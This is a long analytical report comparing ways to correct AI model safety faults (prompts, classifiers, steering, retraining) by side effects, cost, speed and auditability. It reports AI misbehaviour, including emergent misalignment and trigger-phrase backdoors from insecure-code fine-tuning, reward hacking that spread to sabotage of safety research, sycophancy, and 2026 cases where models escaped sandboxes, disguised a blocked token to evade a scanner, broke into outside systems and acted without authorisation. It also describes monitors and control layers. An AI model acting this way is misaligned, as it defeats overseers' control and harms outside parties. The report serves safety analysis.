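Developers can combine methods, but the benefits don't always add up. In the OpenOOD tests, Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix and ASH work well together. AugMix is a training method that shows the classifier altered versions of each image, such as ones with different colours or contrast. In the ImageNet-1K tests on similar images, AugMix raised the AUROC of the plain highest probability by 1.5 points and that of ASH by 4.0 points, to 82.2%, the best result in the benchmark. The researchers think the varied images teach the classifier to rely on the object itself instead of accidental details, which gives ASH more useful activations.

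RegMixup, which also trains on blended images, raised the highest-probability detector's score from 83.3% to 84.1% on a 200-category version of ImageNet but lowered ASH's from 82.4% to 79.4%. A developer who judged RegMixup by the first detector would have approved it, even though it would weaken a system that used ASH.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (*One Model, Many Behaviors*, 2026) looked for such effects on a larger scale. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 classifiers that had the same design and training images but different training methods. Detection improved as classifier accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the standard classifier, then declined as newer training methods raised accuracy further. The decline was slight on average (a correlation of −0.08), but it was pronounced for some detectors, including ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, and negligible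 for others.

Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to training methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images. These methods compress the classifier's activations and narrow the range of its scores, so the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Adversarially trained classifiers also tended to have lower accuracy and poorer detection. Retraining a classifier to resist deliberate noise may therefore make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, even though the detector hasn't changed.

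Researchers have expected the two approaches to complement each other. *FedFACT* (2025) argues that training removes bias from a model's internal representations, while post-processing adjusts its outputs with little computation, and recommends using both. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, tested the two together on census data and Brazilian exam results. They trained a model until the gap between groups fell below a set level, then adjusted its outputs to narrow the gap further. The combination's results usually fell between those of the two methods used alone, though it occasionally did slightly better than either.

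Another result in the same paper suggests why the combination fails to beat training alone. Given enough data and good enough estimates, each method approaches the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness, which leaves little for the other to improve. The paper's own explanation, that post-processing can't correct bias inside the model, is true but doesn't account for this failure. The gains from AugMix and ASH add up because AugMix improves the activations that ASH uses, whereas the two fairness methods largely make the same correction.

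## Which approach does more damage to the model's other behaviour?

A safety fix can work on the behaviour it targets and still make the system worse at something else. The most familiar damage is false refusal, where the system refuses harmless requests. The system can also lose a general ability, such as mathematics. It can have regressions, where it fails individual requests it used to handle well, even while its average score rises. Training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the fix, as when training on code changes what a model writes about people.

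A test for one kind of damage can miss others, and few researchers test for every kind. Si and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on training-free methods. In 22 of them, the aim was to reduce unsafe answers or jailbreaks, but the papers rarely examined side effects such as false refusals.

### Counting what a fix breaks

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 questions before and after a fix, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The fix may have corrected 20 wrong answers and broken nothing. It may also have corrected all 100 wrong answers and broken 80 right ones, since the totals would be the same. To find out, the developer has to compare the answers question by question. The result might look like this:

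| | Right after the fix | Wrong after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 870 | 30 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 50 |

Researchers call the 30 broken answers negative flips. In 2019 Bansal and colleagues proposed a related measure, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, which here is 870/900, or 96.7%. They were studying people who work with an AI system and learn when to trust it. A doctor who knows that a system reads one kind of scan reliably may stop checking those scans. If an update makes the system misread them, the doctor and the system together may do worse than before, even though the system is more accurate overall.

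Pairing the answers also makes it easier to tell a real change from luck. McNemar's test uses only the 80 answers that changed. If the fix made no overall difference, each change would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur about 3% of the time. An analyst who treated the two accuracy figures as if they came from separate sets of questions would put that chance at about 12% and might dismiss a real improvement. The same test gives the p-value of 0.18 for the Intel wrapper that fixed four items and broke ten.

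A model can pass a test case on one run and fail it on another even when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and data tasks. It solved 81.5% of the tasks at least once but only 73.1% every time, so the results for nine tasks varied. A developer therefore needs several runs before and after a fix to know which cases the fix broke.

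Retraining can make any answer worse, because all the answers depend on the same weights. In 2021 Yan and colleagues found that new image classifiers got some images wrong that the old ones had got right, even when the new ones were clearly more accurate. They reduced the number of these errors, called negative flips, by training the new classifier to imitate the old one, especially on images the old one had got right. In 2024 Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple tried a similar idea on language models, and cut negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Neither method removed them all. Imitating the old model also has a drawback in safety work, because it can preserve behaviour that the developer wants to remove.

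### Eight corrections on four models

Si and colleagues looked for several kinds of damage from eight methods that need no training. They tested the methods on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2023 and 2024.

Four of the methods add text to the prompt. One is the safety prompt Meta published with Llama 2. SAGE has the model judge whether a request is safe before answering it, Goal Prioritization tells it to put safety before helpfulness and includes examples, and Intention Analysis has it first describe what the user wants. Two others, CAA and SEA, change the model's activations. The last two adjust the scores for possible next words. DoLa compares the scores from different layers of the network. ROSE runs the model a second time with a prompt meant to produce bad answers, then lowers the scores of words that rank highly with that prompt.

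The table shows what Meta's safety prompt did to each model. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous, so false refusals would be rarer in ordinary use. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.5% → 90.0% | 9% → 23% | 55.6% → 52.1% |
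| Llama 2 7B | 98.5% → 100% | 40% → 91% | 23.7% → 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5% → 97.5% | 5% → 10% | 45.4% → 28.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0% → 97.5% | 0% → 3% | 63.8% → 55.7% |

On Mistral, the prompt's safety benefit was plausibly worth the damage to other behaviour. The prompt also cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 78% to 10%, although another still succeeded 61% of the time. On Llama 2, the trade-off was very bad, because the model already refused nearly all harmful requests and the prompt mostly made it refuse harmless ones. The larger Llama 3.1 model gained about as much safety as the smaller one, with less damage to its other behaviour.

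The drop on MMLU, which tests subjects such as history and physics, is more surprising. A paragraph about being safe and respectful lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 17 points. Some of that drop may come from how the researchers asked the questions. Even without the prompt, Llama 2 scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test partly measures whether a model answers in the expected form. The prompt also lowered all four models' accuracy on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Mistral's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 76.8% with the prompt, and to 47.0% with Goal Prioritization. Methods that don't retrain a model can therefore also affect its unrelated behaviour.

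Steering did a different kind of damage. When Si and colleagues applied a CAA vector against sycophancy to Mistral, refusals of harmful requests rose from 67.5% to 79%, but false refusals doubled to 18%. The model's score for open-ended conversation on MT-Bench's 1-to-10 scale fell from 8.18 to 1.74. Its MMLU score stayed at 55.6%, so a developer who tested only with multiple-choice questions would have seen no loss of ability. The settings probably caused the damage, since Stickland and colleagues had steered Llama 2 away from sycophancy with hardly any loss of quality. Si and colleagues took a single layer and strength from earlier work and used them on all three smaller models.

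Methods that adjust word scores did less damage. DoLa had little effect either way. ROSE raised Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 48.7% to 56.1%, but lowered its BBQ score by 19 points.

The safety figures in this study need some caution because the researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases. This method would count an answer that opens with "I cannot" and then helps anyway as a refusal, and nonsense as compliance. When one version of SEA was used to steer Llama 3.1 70B, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 88% to zero, and the MT-Bench score fell to 1.0, the lowest possible. The model had probably stopped writing usable text, which is a serious failure but a different one from complying with harmful requests.

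The test for watermarks, the hidden patterns of word choice that mark a text as machine-written, has a similar problem. The combinations of methods that produced the strongest watermarks gave answers that scored below 2 out of 10, so a model can do well on this test while writing very poor text.

Si and colleagues tried eight of these combinations, each made of a prompt, a version of SEA, and either DoLa or ROSE. None improved safety, truthfulness and bias together. They tested them only on Llama 2, which already refused 98.5% of harmful requests, so there was almost no room to improve safety. The combination they rate best overall uses Meta's prompt, the truthfulness version of SEA, and DoLa. It raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 31.5% to 33.7%, but it also raised false refusals from 40% to 83%, which is hard to reconcile with their description of minimal losses. Replacing the truthfulness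 version of SEA with the one meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy on BBQ from 42.9% to 9.5%. Used alone on the same model, the bias version had slightly raised BBQ accuracy, from 46.1% to 48.4%.

Some corrections also slow the model enough that users may notice. On Llama 2, an average MT-Bench answer took 8.6 seconds without any correction, 8.5 with Meta's prompt, about 10.4 with DoLa and 19.3 with ROSE. The CAA vector that encourages refusals took 10.8 seconds, but only because the answers were longer. It did not change the time per token, whereas DoLa added about 65% and ROSE doubled it.

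The study shows that the damage depends heavily on the model, and that a correction applied to every request can make every response worse. It doesn't compare corrections with retraining, because it left out all gradient-based methods.

### The same weights with and without safeguards

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models show more clearly how much a wrapper degrades a current model, because each pair shares one set of weights. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. The system notified users when it passed a flagged request to Opus 4.8. In the more than 95% of sessions without such a switch, Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5.

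An average like this hides large differences between kinds of work. Digital Applied (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of long technical tasks, switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Mowshowitz called the safeguards "overeager". The classifiers were much broader than Anthropic's earlier ones for weapons, which flagged 0.05% of traffic.

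For version 5.1, Anthropic published how much these interventions lowered performance. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. That gap of 5.1 points was larger than version 5's gap of about three points. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote to the announcement that attributes the 5.1-point gap to tasks where "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened", so the current gap is probably smaller.

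The 5.1-point gap is only about twice its standard error of 2.3 to 2.8 points, so separate samples could differ by that much by chance. Paddo is therefore a little too confident in concluding from the roughly two-point standard error of each score that the gap is clearly real. But both versions attempted the same 66 tasks, which makes a paired comparison possible, and Anthropic can see on which tasks the safeguards activated. This makes the explanation more convincing than the two averages alone would.

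Whether the lost points count as damage depends on the tasks. Anthropic wants Fable to be worse at hacking, and Fable 5.1 scores almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, as intended. Terminal-Bench 4.0, however, emphasises work such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and speeding up graphics chips. Paddo says it contains no cybersecurity. The system card describes only what the test emphasises, so a few tasks may have involved security, but most of the loss seems to come from false alarms.

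A fallback model reduces the harm from a false alarm only if the surrounding software can switch to it. On OSWorld, where the model operates a computer through its screen, Fable 5.1 scored zero on some tasks because the safeguards intervened. On Toolathlon, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, took over part or all of 11 of the 324 attempts, and the classifiers ended another four. Those four failures lowered the final score by at most 1.2 percentage points.

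The fallback also has weaknesses. Anthropic ran its automated behaviour tests on the complete system and found it slightly worse on several measures, because a less well-behaved model was answering some requests. Paddo points to tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In the hardest coding version, the safeguards passed 64% of requests to a fallback. All the successful attacks were on those requests, and none succeeded in the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself.

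This doesn't prove that the fallback model made the attacks succeed, because the classifiers had sent it the most suspicious requests. Paddo accepts that the classifiers are supposed to flag such material. But a user who triggers a false alarm while an agent is reading untrusted web pages gets a model with weaker defences. A wrapper that switches models can therefore reduce safety slightly, as well as making the model less useful.

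Anthropic could reduce these problems without changing the model's weights. According to paddo, Anthropic says its newer safeguards wrongly block cybersecurity-related requests 60% less often.

### What a new round of training changes

For version 5.1, by contrast, Anthropic trained a new model. Most abilities improved over version 5, some greatly. The score on a test of scientific work at the command line, for example, rose from 24.7% to 52.6%. But Anthropic's system card also records several things that got worse.

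Without a system prompt, the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 3.06% in Fable 5 to 5.33% in Fable 5.1. In many of the new failures, the model refused the request but then added practical detail meant to reduce harm, such as how to inject drugs more safely. False refusals were close to zero in both versions. In longer conversations, Fable 5.1 did worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. It was also more likely to write deliberate falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was faked, if the system prompt called for them and the model rated the harm as low.

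Its coding changed more subtly. When given longer to think, Fable 5.1 sometimes made small edits nobody had requested, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file. One coding test counts any change outside the task as a failure. Fable 5's score on that test kept rising with more thinking, while Fable 5.1's peaked at the medium setting.

Anthropic probably didn't intend these changes, and the system card doesn't trace them to particular parts of the training, so they are evidence about new models in general more than about safety training. On claude.ai, the system prompt reduced harmful answers to 0.47%, almost the same rate as Fable 5's, but led to false refusals in 0.34% of cases. Anthropic used a wrapper to compensate for a regression that training had introduced, as it had done with Fable 5's handling of conversations about suicide.

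In 2022 OpenAI reported that RLHF had made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Researchers call this kind of loss from safety training an alignment tax. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the RLHF training removed much of it.

Safety fine-tuning can do much more damage to reasoning models. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight reasoning model on two kinds of safety examples. In the first kind, the reasoning was a single short sentence saying that the model should not answer. Training on these examples cut harmful answers from about 60% to under 1%, but it lowered average accuracy on three difficult tests of mathematics and science by about 31 percentage points. The second kind contained longer, careful reasoning about safety. Training on these lowered accuracy by only about 7 points, but the model still gave harmful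 answers about 31% of the time.

The short examples probably taught the model to think less as well as to refuse more. If so, how much reasoning ability it loses depends on how closely the safety examples resemble the reasoning the developer wants to keep. Careful examples don't always prevent the loss, since the method that SafeReAct outperformed used them and one model still lost much of its skill at mathematics.

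A safety fix need not weaken a model's other abilities. SafeReAct largely avoided this loss by training on reasoning tasks at the same time, and using DPO to reduce toxic language slightly raised Mistral's average score on general tests. A safety fix that lowers mathematics scores by 20 points is a sign of poor training data or a lack of training to preserve other abilities, and a developer who tests for the loss can usually try again.

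### When a narrow lesson spreads

Sometimes training changes behaviour that no sensible test plan would have covered. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with code containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or dangerous, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

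Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples asked for it for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage its users, and applied it to other subjects. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, so a developer who didn't know the phrase could have run thousands of paired tests without finding a regression.

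Researchers later found that misaligned models can be easy to repair. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI restored them by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. Soligo and colleagues used an internal edit instead. They found a direction in one misaligned model's activations and removed it from other misaligned models trained on different data, which eliminated most of the misbehaviour that training had caused.

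In November 2025 Anthropic described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and then began to misbehave more widely, even sabotaging research on AI safety. Ordinary safety training on conversations only partly repaired this, because the model then behaved well in conversations but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, apparently because cheating then no longer implied anything about its character.

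These experiments began with bad training data, whereas a developer who retrains for safety normally uses good data. But developers don't always know which behaviour their data rewards. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, and later concluded that this had weakened the training that limited flattery. It had not measured flattery in its pre-release tests.

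### Keeping the damage to flagged requests

Retraining carries the widest risk because it can cause all four kinds of damage on any request, including requests the developer never thought to test. Wrappers more often cause false refusals and weaker answers. Internal edits tend to worsen free-form writing, sometimes without affecting multiple-choice scores. Within each approach, the damage also depends on how often the correction acts.

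A classifier leaves the answer unchanged when it lets a request through, so regressions can occur only among flagged requests, and the developer has a list of those. In the Toolathlon test, Fable 5.1's safeguards acted on 15 of 324 attempts, so they cannot have changed more than 15 results, whereas retraining could have changed any of the 324. Conditional steering also limits its side effects to the requests that trigger it. A safety prompt added to every request can affect every answer, which is why Meta's prompt could lower scores on general knowledge.

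Confinement works less well for agents, because one flag can spoil a long task. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.2% of an agent's steps, each independently. A task of 24 steps, about the average length in the Toolathlon test, then has a 1 − 0.998²⁴ = 4.7% chance of at least one false alarm. With 100 steps, the chance is 18%. A classifier that rarely interrupts conversations may therefore interrupt a large share of long technical tasks. This is one plausible reason why Fable 5 switched models much more often on Terminal-Bench than in ordinary sessions.

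A developer can also confine the damage from retraining by keeping the original model for ordinary requests and using a classifier to send harmful ones to a copy with more safety training. A loss of mathematical skill in the copy would then rarely matter. Removable patches allow the same thing with less memory. However, any harmful request the classifier misses reaches the uncorrected model. Confinement therefore suits dangers that a classifier can recognise in the request, such as a question about nerve gas. If the fault is that the model flatters people or sabotages its work, nobody can pick out the affected requests in advance, so the correction has to apply to every request and may cause side effects in any of them.

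## What does each approach cost, and how fast can it be applied?

A wrapper adds a cost to every request, while most of the cost of retraining comes before anyone uses the new version. Which approach is cheaper therefore depends partly on how many requests the model will answer.

### Paying once or paying for every answer

Retraining has a fixed cost for data, computing and a new round of safety tests. The computing can be quick. The safety fine-tuning that Stickland and colleagues tried on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 50 minutes on one chip, and preparing the data for generative replay took 13 minutes. Testing is harder to shorten because the developer has to check the whole model again. Arif and colleagues list long validation cycles among the reasons retraining is poorly suited to frequent small fixes.

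Rules and company policies add to the testing. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to revising its safety reports when further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase its risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models).

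A wrapper can have a fixed cost too, such as training a classifier, but a line in a system prompt costs almost nothing to write. The larger expense usually comes later, from extra computing and staff who review flags. The added checks also tend to slow answers.

Let F be the fixed cost of retraining, c the cost of producing one answer, and o the wrapper's overhead as a share of c. After N answers the wrapper has cost N·c·o, which equals the cost of retraining when

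N = F / (c·o)

If the model will give fewer answers than this, the wrapper is cheaper.

Suppose, for illustration, that retraining costs $200,000 and an answer costs one cent. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers had an overhead of roughly 24%, and its latest have roughly 1%. At 24%, the wrapper's added cost would equal the cost of retraining after about 83 million answers, and at 1% after 2 billion. A service that gives 10 million answers a day would reach the first number in about eight days and the second in 200. A service that gives 10,000 a day would take about 23 years to reach the first.

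Human review can cost more than computing. If the wrapper flags 0.05% of exchanges and staff check each flag at $2, review adds an average of $0.001 per answer, ten times the computing cost of the 1% wrapper. This lowers the break-even point from 2 billion answers to about 182 million. The developer would then save far more by reducing false alarms than by speeding up the classifier.

The formula also assumes that both fixes work equally well. To drop that assumption, let q be the share of requests that would get a harmful answer without either fix, h the cost of one such answer, and e_w and e_r the shares of them that the wrapper and retraining prevent. The break-even point becomes

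N = F / [c·o − q·h·(e_w − e_r)]

Suppose q is one in 100,000, a harmful answer costs $500, and the wrapper prevents 90% of harmful answers while retraining prevents 60%. The wrapper saves $0.0015 more per answer in avoided harm than retraining does. At 24% overhead, this raises the break-even point, after which retraining is cheaper, from 83 million answers to 222 million. If a harmful answer costs $1,000, the savings exceed the overhead and retraining never becomes cheaper. Nobody can confidently estimate the cost of helping someone build a biological weapon, but computing costs hardly matter for harms that serious.

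One wrapper can guard several models, though the developer would still have to test it on each one. Retraining has to be done separately for each model, so its fixed cost for three models is 3F. If the wrapper adds 24% overhead, the three models would have to give 250 million answers in total before retraining paid off.

The developer may also have to pay F again with every release. If a release lasts six months, the service has to give about 460,000 answers a day to reach 83 million in that time. But a developer who is training a new version anyway can add safety examples to that run, which makes F much smaller.

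Retraining can also involve a wrapper's running costs. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, and an agent may use real software tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations at every token during such training and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models. If the whole $200,000 in the example were spent generating answers, monitoring would add $40,000 and raise the break-even point from 83 million answers to 100 million.

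eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) equates this with giving up a fifth of a computing cluster, which is too high. Twenty units of monitoring for every 100 units monitored is a sixth of the total, and the cluster also does work that needs no monitoring, such as updating the weights.

### Hours for a prompt, months for training

When a model is already misbehaving in public, speed matters more than cost. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and concluded by 27 April that the model flattered users too much. According to the company's account the following week, staff changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

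OpenAI's rollback removed the faulty training along with everything else in the update, including changes to how the model used memory and newer data. It did nothing to prevent the same fault in the next update. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because its other tests and the reactions of trial users looked good. Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for flattery and said it would treat it as a reason to block a release.

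Correcting the training took longer than the rollback. OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less, in August 2025, more than three months after the rollback. On prompts designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5.

The prompt itself was at fault with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Late on 7 July 2025, a code change added old instructions to the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X. Under these instructions, Grok was to match the tone of each post and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, among other things. The next day it praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. xAI switched off its replies after about 16 hours, then deleted the instructions and reorganised the code around them.

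xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, in which case retraining would have been slow and pointless. That explanation is probably incomplete. Musk wrote the same month that several hours of work on the system prompt had not produced the behaviour he wanted, blamed bad material in the training data, and promised to choose the data for a later model more carefully. Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, also needed a prompt change within a week. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the earlier scandal and called itself "MechaHitler".

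A developer can change a prompt in minutes, but the change can introduce a new fault. Prompt changes therefore need some of the testing that developers give to new weights, even though testing delays urgent fixes.

Arif and colleagues designed their learned prefix as an option between changing the prompt and waiting for the next model. They say that developers typically issue major versions once or twice a year, which leaves customers using models with known faults between releases. At two bytes per number, their prefix for Llama 2 7B takes up about 0.4 megabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the model, so a customer could download the prefix in seconds. Some companies have since shortened the time between releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached version 5.2 by November.

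### Repairing a model and its monitor together

In about May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what went wrong when staff began to use the model.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its entry on GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then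 split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, steps that could each look acceptable on their own.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour, so the company withdrew staff access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user reviews it. Staff regained limited access several weeks before the July account, and by then OpenAI had seen no further serious evasion of its safeguards.

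Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it ran. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and a replay doesn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour.

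The company changed the training and the monitoring at the same time, so we can't tell from its results how much each change contributed. Changing both at once is still reasonable in an urgent repair, because the monitor may catch what the new training fails to prevent.

Withdrawing the model could not undo its earlier effects. OpenAI closed the GitHub entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

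### Keeping the model back

A developer who has neither a good correction nor a retrained model can withhold or withdraw the model until one is ready. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to do this.

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

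OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes four layers of protection: the model's alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. The balance between them changes as more people use the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. When staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious users. A model has to pass a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI may stop training or delay a release if the evidence isn't good enough.

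Even stopping a model takes time. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company did not stop the work for two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it found the cause and added two independent barriers. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but people could still take hours to decide whether to give that order while the model keeps running.

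Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. If an engineer costs $10,000 a week, an invented figure, four weeks of this would cost $6 million, or 30 times the price of retraining in the break-even example, not counting the delayed products.

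Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in a further pause, announced on 30 November, Anthropic has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

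A delay improves safety only if the developer uses the time to fix something. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic wants to make its weights harder to steal and improve the model's alignment, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The company is moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from its model-building teams to safety and security work.

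Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but the model can still do damage while its developer trains and tests it. The OpenAI models that posted to GitHub, broke into Hugging Face and contacted the chatbot were all unreleased. To prevent such incidents, a developer also has to restrict training or internal use. Lotz reports that Anthropic plans a small restriction of this kind. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later ones more capable.

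### When temporary fixes accumulate

A quick fix, such as a prompt change, makes a lasting fix less urgent. OpenAI replaced its prompt change for GPT-4o within days because it could revert to an older version of the model. Anthropic's prompt fix for Fable 5's answers about illegal drugs stayed in place longer because version 5.1 still needed prompt instructions on that subject.

In August eWeek asked whether OpenAI's new emergency safeguards would become standing requirements, and the monitoring apparently has. At first OpenAI required it mainly for reinforcement learning and for tests in which models used tools. By November, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI was monitoring everything its frontier models produced in research and internal use. Permanent monitoring makes sense if it is a separate layer of protection, but OpenAI then has to keep paying for it however well it trains its models.

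Several small fixes can together cost enough to justify retraining, even if each one looks too cheap to replace. If an answer costs one cent, a wrapper that adds 2% to that cost will have added $200,000, the price of a training run in this example, after a billion answers. Ten such wrappers add 20%, so if one training run could replace them all, it would pay for itself after 100 million answers.

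False alarms also add up. If ten filters each independently flag 0.5% of harmless requests, together they flag 4.9%. Fixes can also interfere with each other, as happens with learned prefixes and with successive edits to a model's facts. Ten fixes form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so testing the combinations may soon take more work than writing the fixes.

Instructions that a developer no longer uses can also take effect again. xAI had retired the instructions behind the Grok incident but left them in its code, and a later change reactivated them. A developer can reduce this risk by testing every new release with and without each temporary fix, and deleting the fixes that the release no longer needs. If the release still fails without a fix, the developer can use the failed cases to train the next version.

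## Which approach is easier to audit?

Wrappers are usually easier to audit than retraining because they are small and separate from the model. But an audit of a wrapper doesn't cover the model underneath, which may still be unsafe. A developer can safely delete an old fix only if somebody has kept a record of it and knows what it does. Regulators, customers and independent researchers need the same information to check the developer's safety claims.

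### Five tests

Auditability can mean several things, so it helps to ask five questions about a fix:

1. Can an outsider see what the developer changed?
2. Can an auditor trace a single decision to its cause?
3. Can an auditor test the component alone?
4. Can somebody else reproduce the result?
5. Can the developer reverse the change?

The table applies them to five kinds of fix, assuming that the developer cooperates.

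| Fix | See the change | Trace a decision | Test it alone | Reproduce the result | Reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rule | Yes, in plain words | Partly, by deleting the rule and asking again | No, a rule does nothing without a model | Yes, with the same model and settings | Delete the text |
| Safety classifier | The written rules and the threshold, but not what it learned | To a score, but not to a reason | Yes | Yes, from the saved classifier | Switch it off |
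| Steering vector | A list of numbers, and the examples behind it | Partly, by running the model without it | No, it fits only one model | Yes, with the same model, layer and strength | Stop adding it |
| Fine-tuning run | The data and settings, but not what the model learned | Rarely | Only as part of the whole model | Answers yes, from the saved weights; the training only roughly | Restore the old copy |
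| Training on filtered data | The filter, and a list of what it removed | Only by training a second model without the filter | The filter yes, its effect on the model no | Only with a budget for pretraining | Go back to an older model |

Even where the answer is yes, an auditor may need several runs, because language models normally choose their words partly at random.

### Why wrappers are easier to check

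Si and colleagues say auditability is one of the main advantages of training-free methods, since a developer can give each change a version number, log it and quickly roll it back, as Intel's Enmo Safety wrapper does. Their argument applies to prompts and steering vectors, but not to trained classifiers.

A classifier with a threshold can leave a useful log. Suppose it shows that version 12 of the classifier gave an answer a score of 0.62 and blocked it because the threshold was 0.60. An auditor then knows which component blocked the answer and that a threshold of 0.65 would have let it through. The developer may also be able to attach a conformal guarantee to the threshold if new cases resemble the calibration cases.

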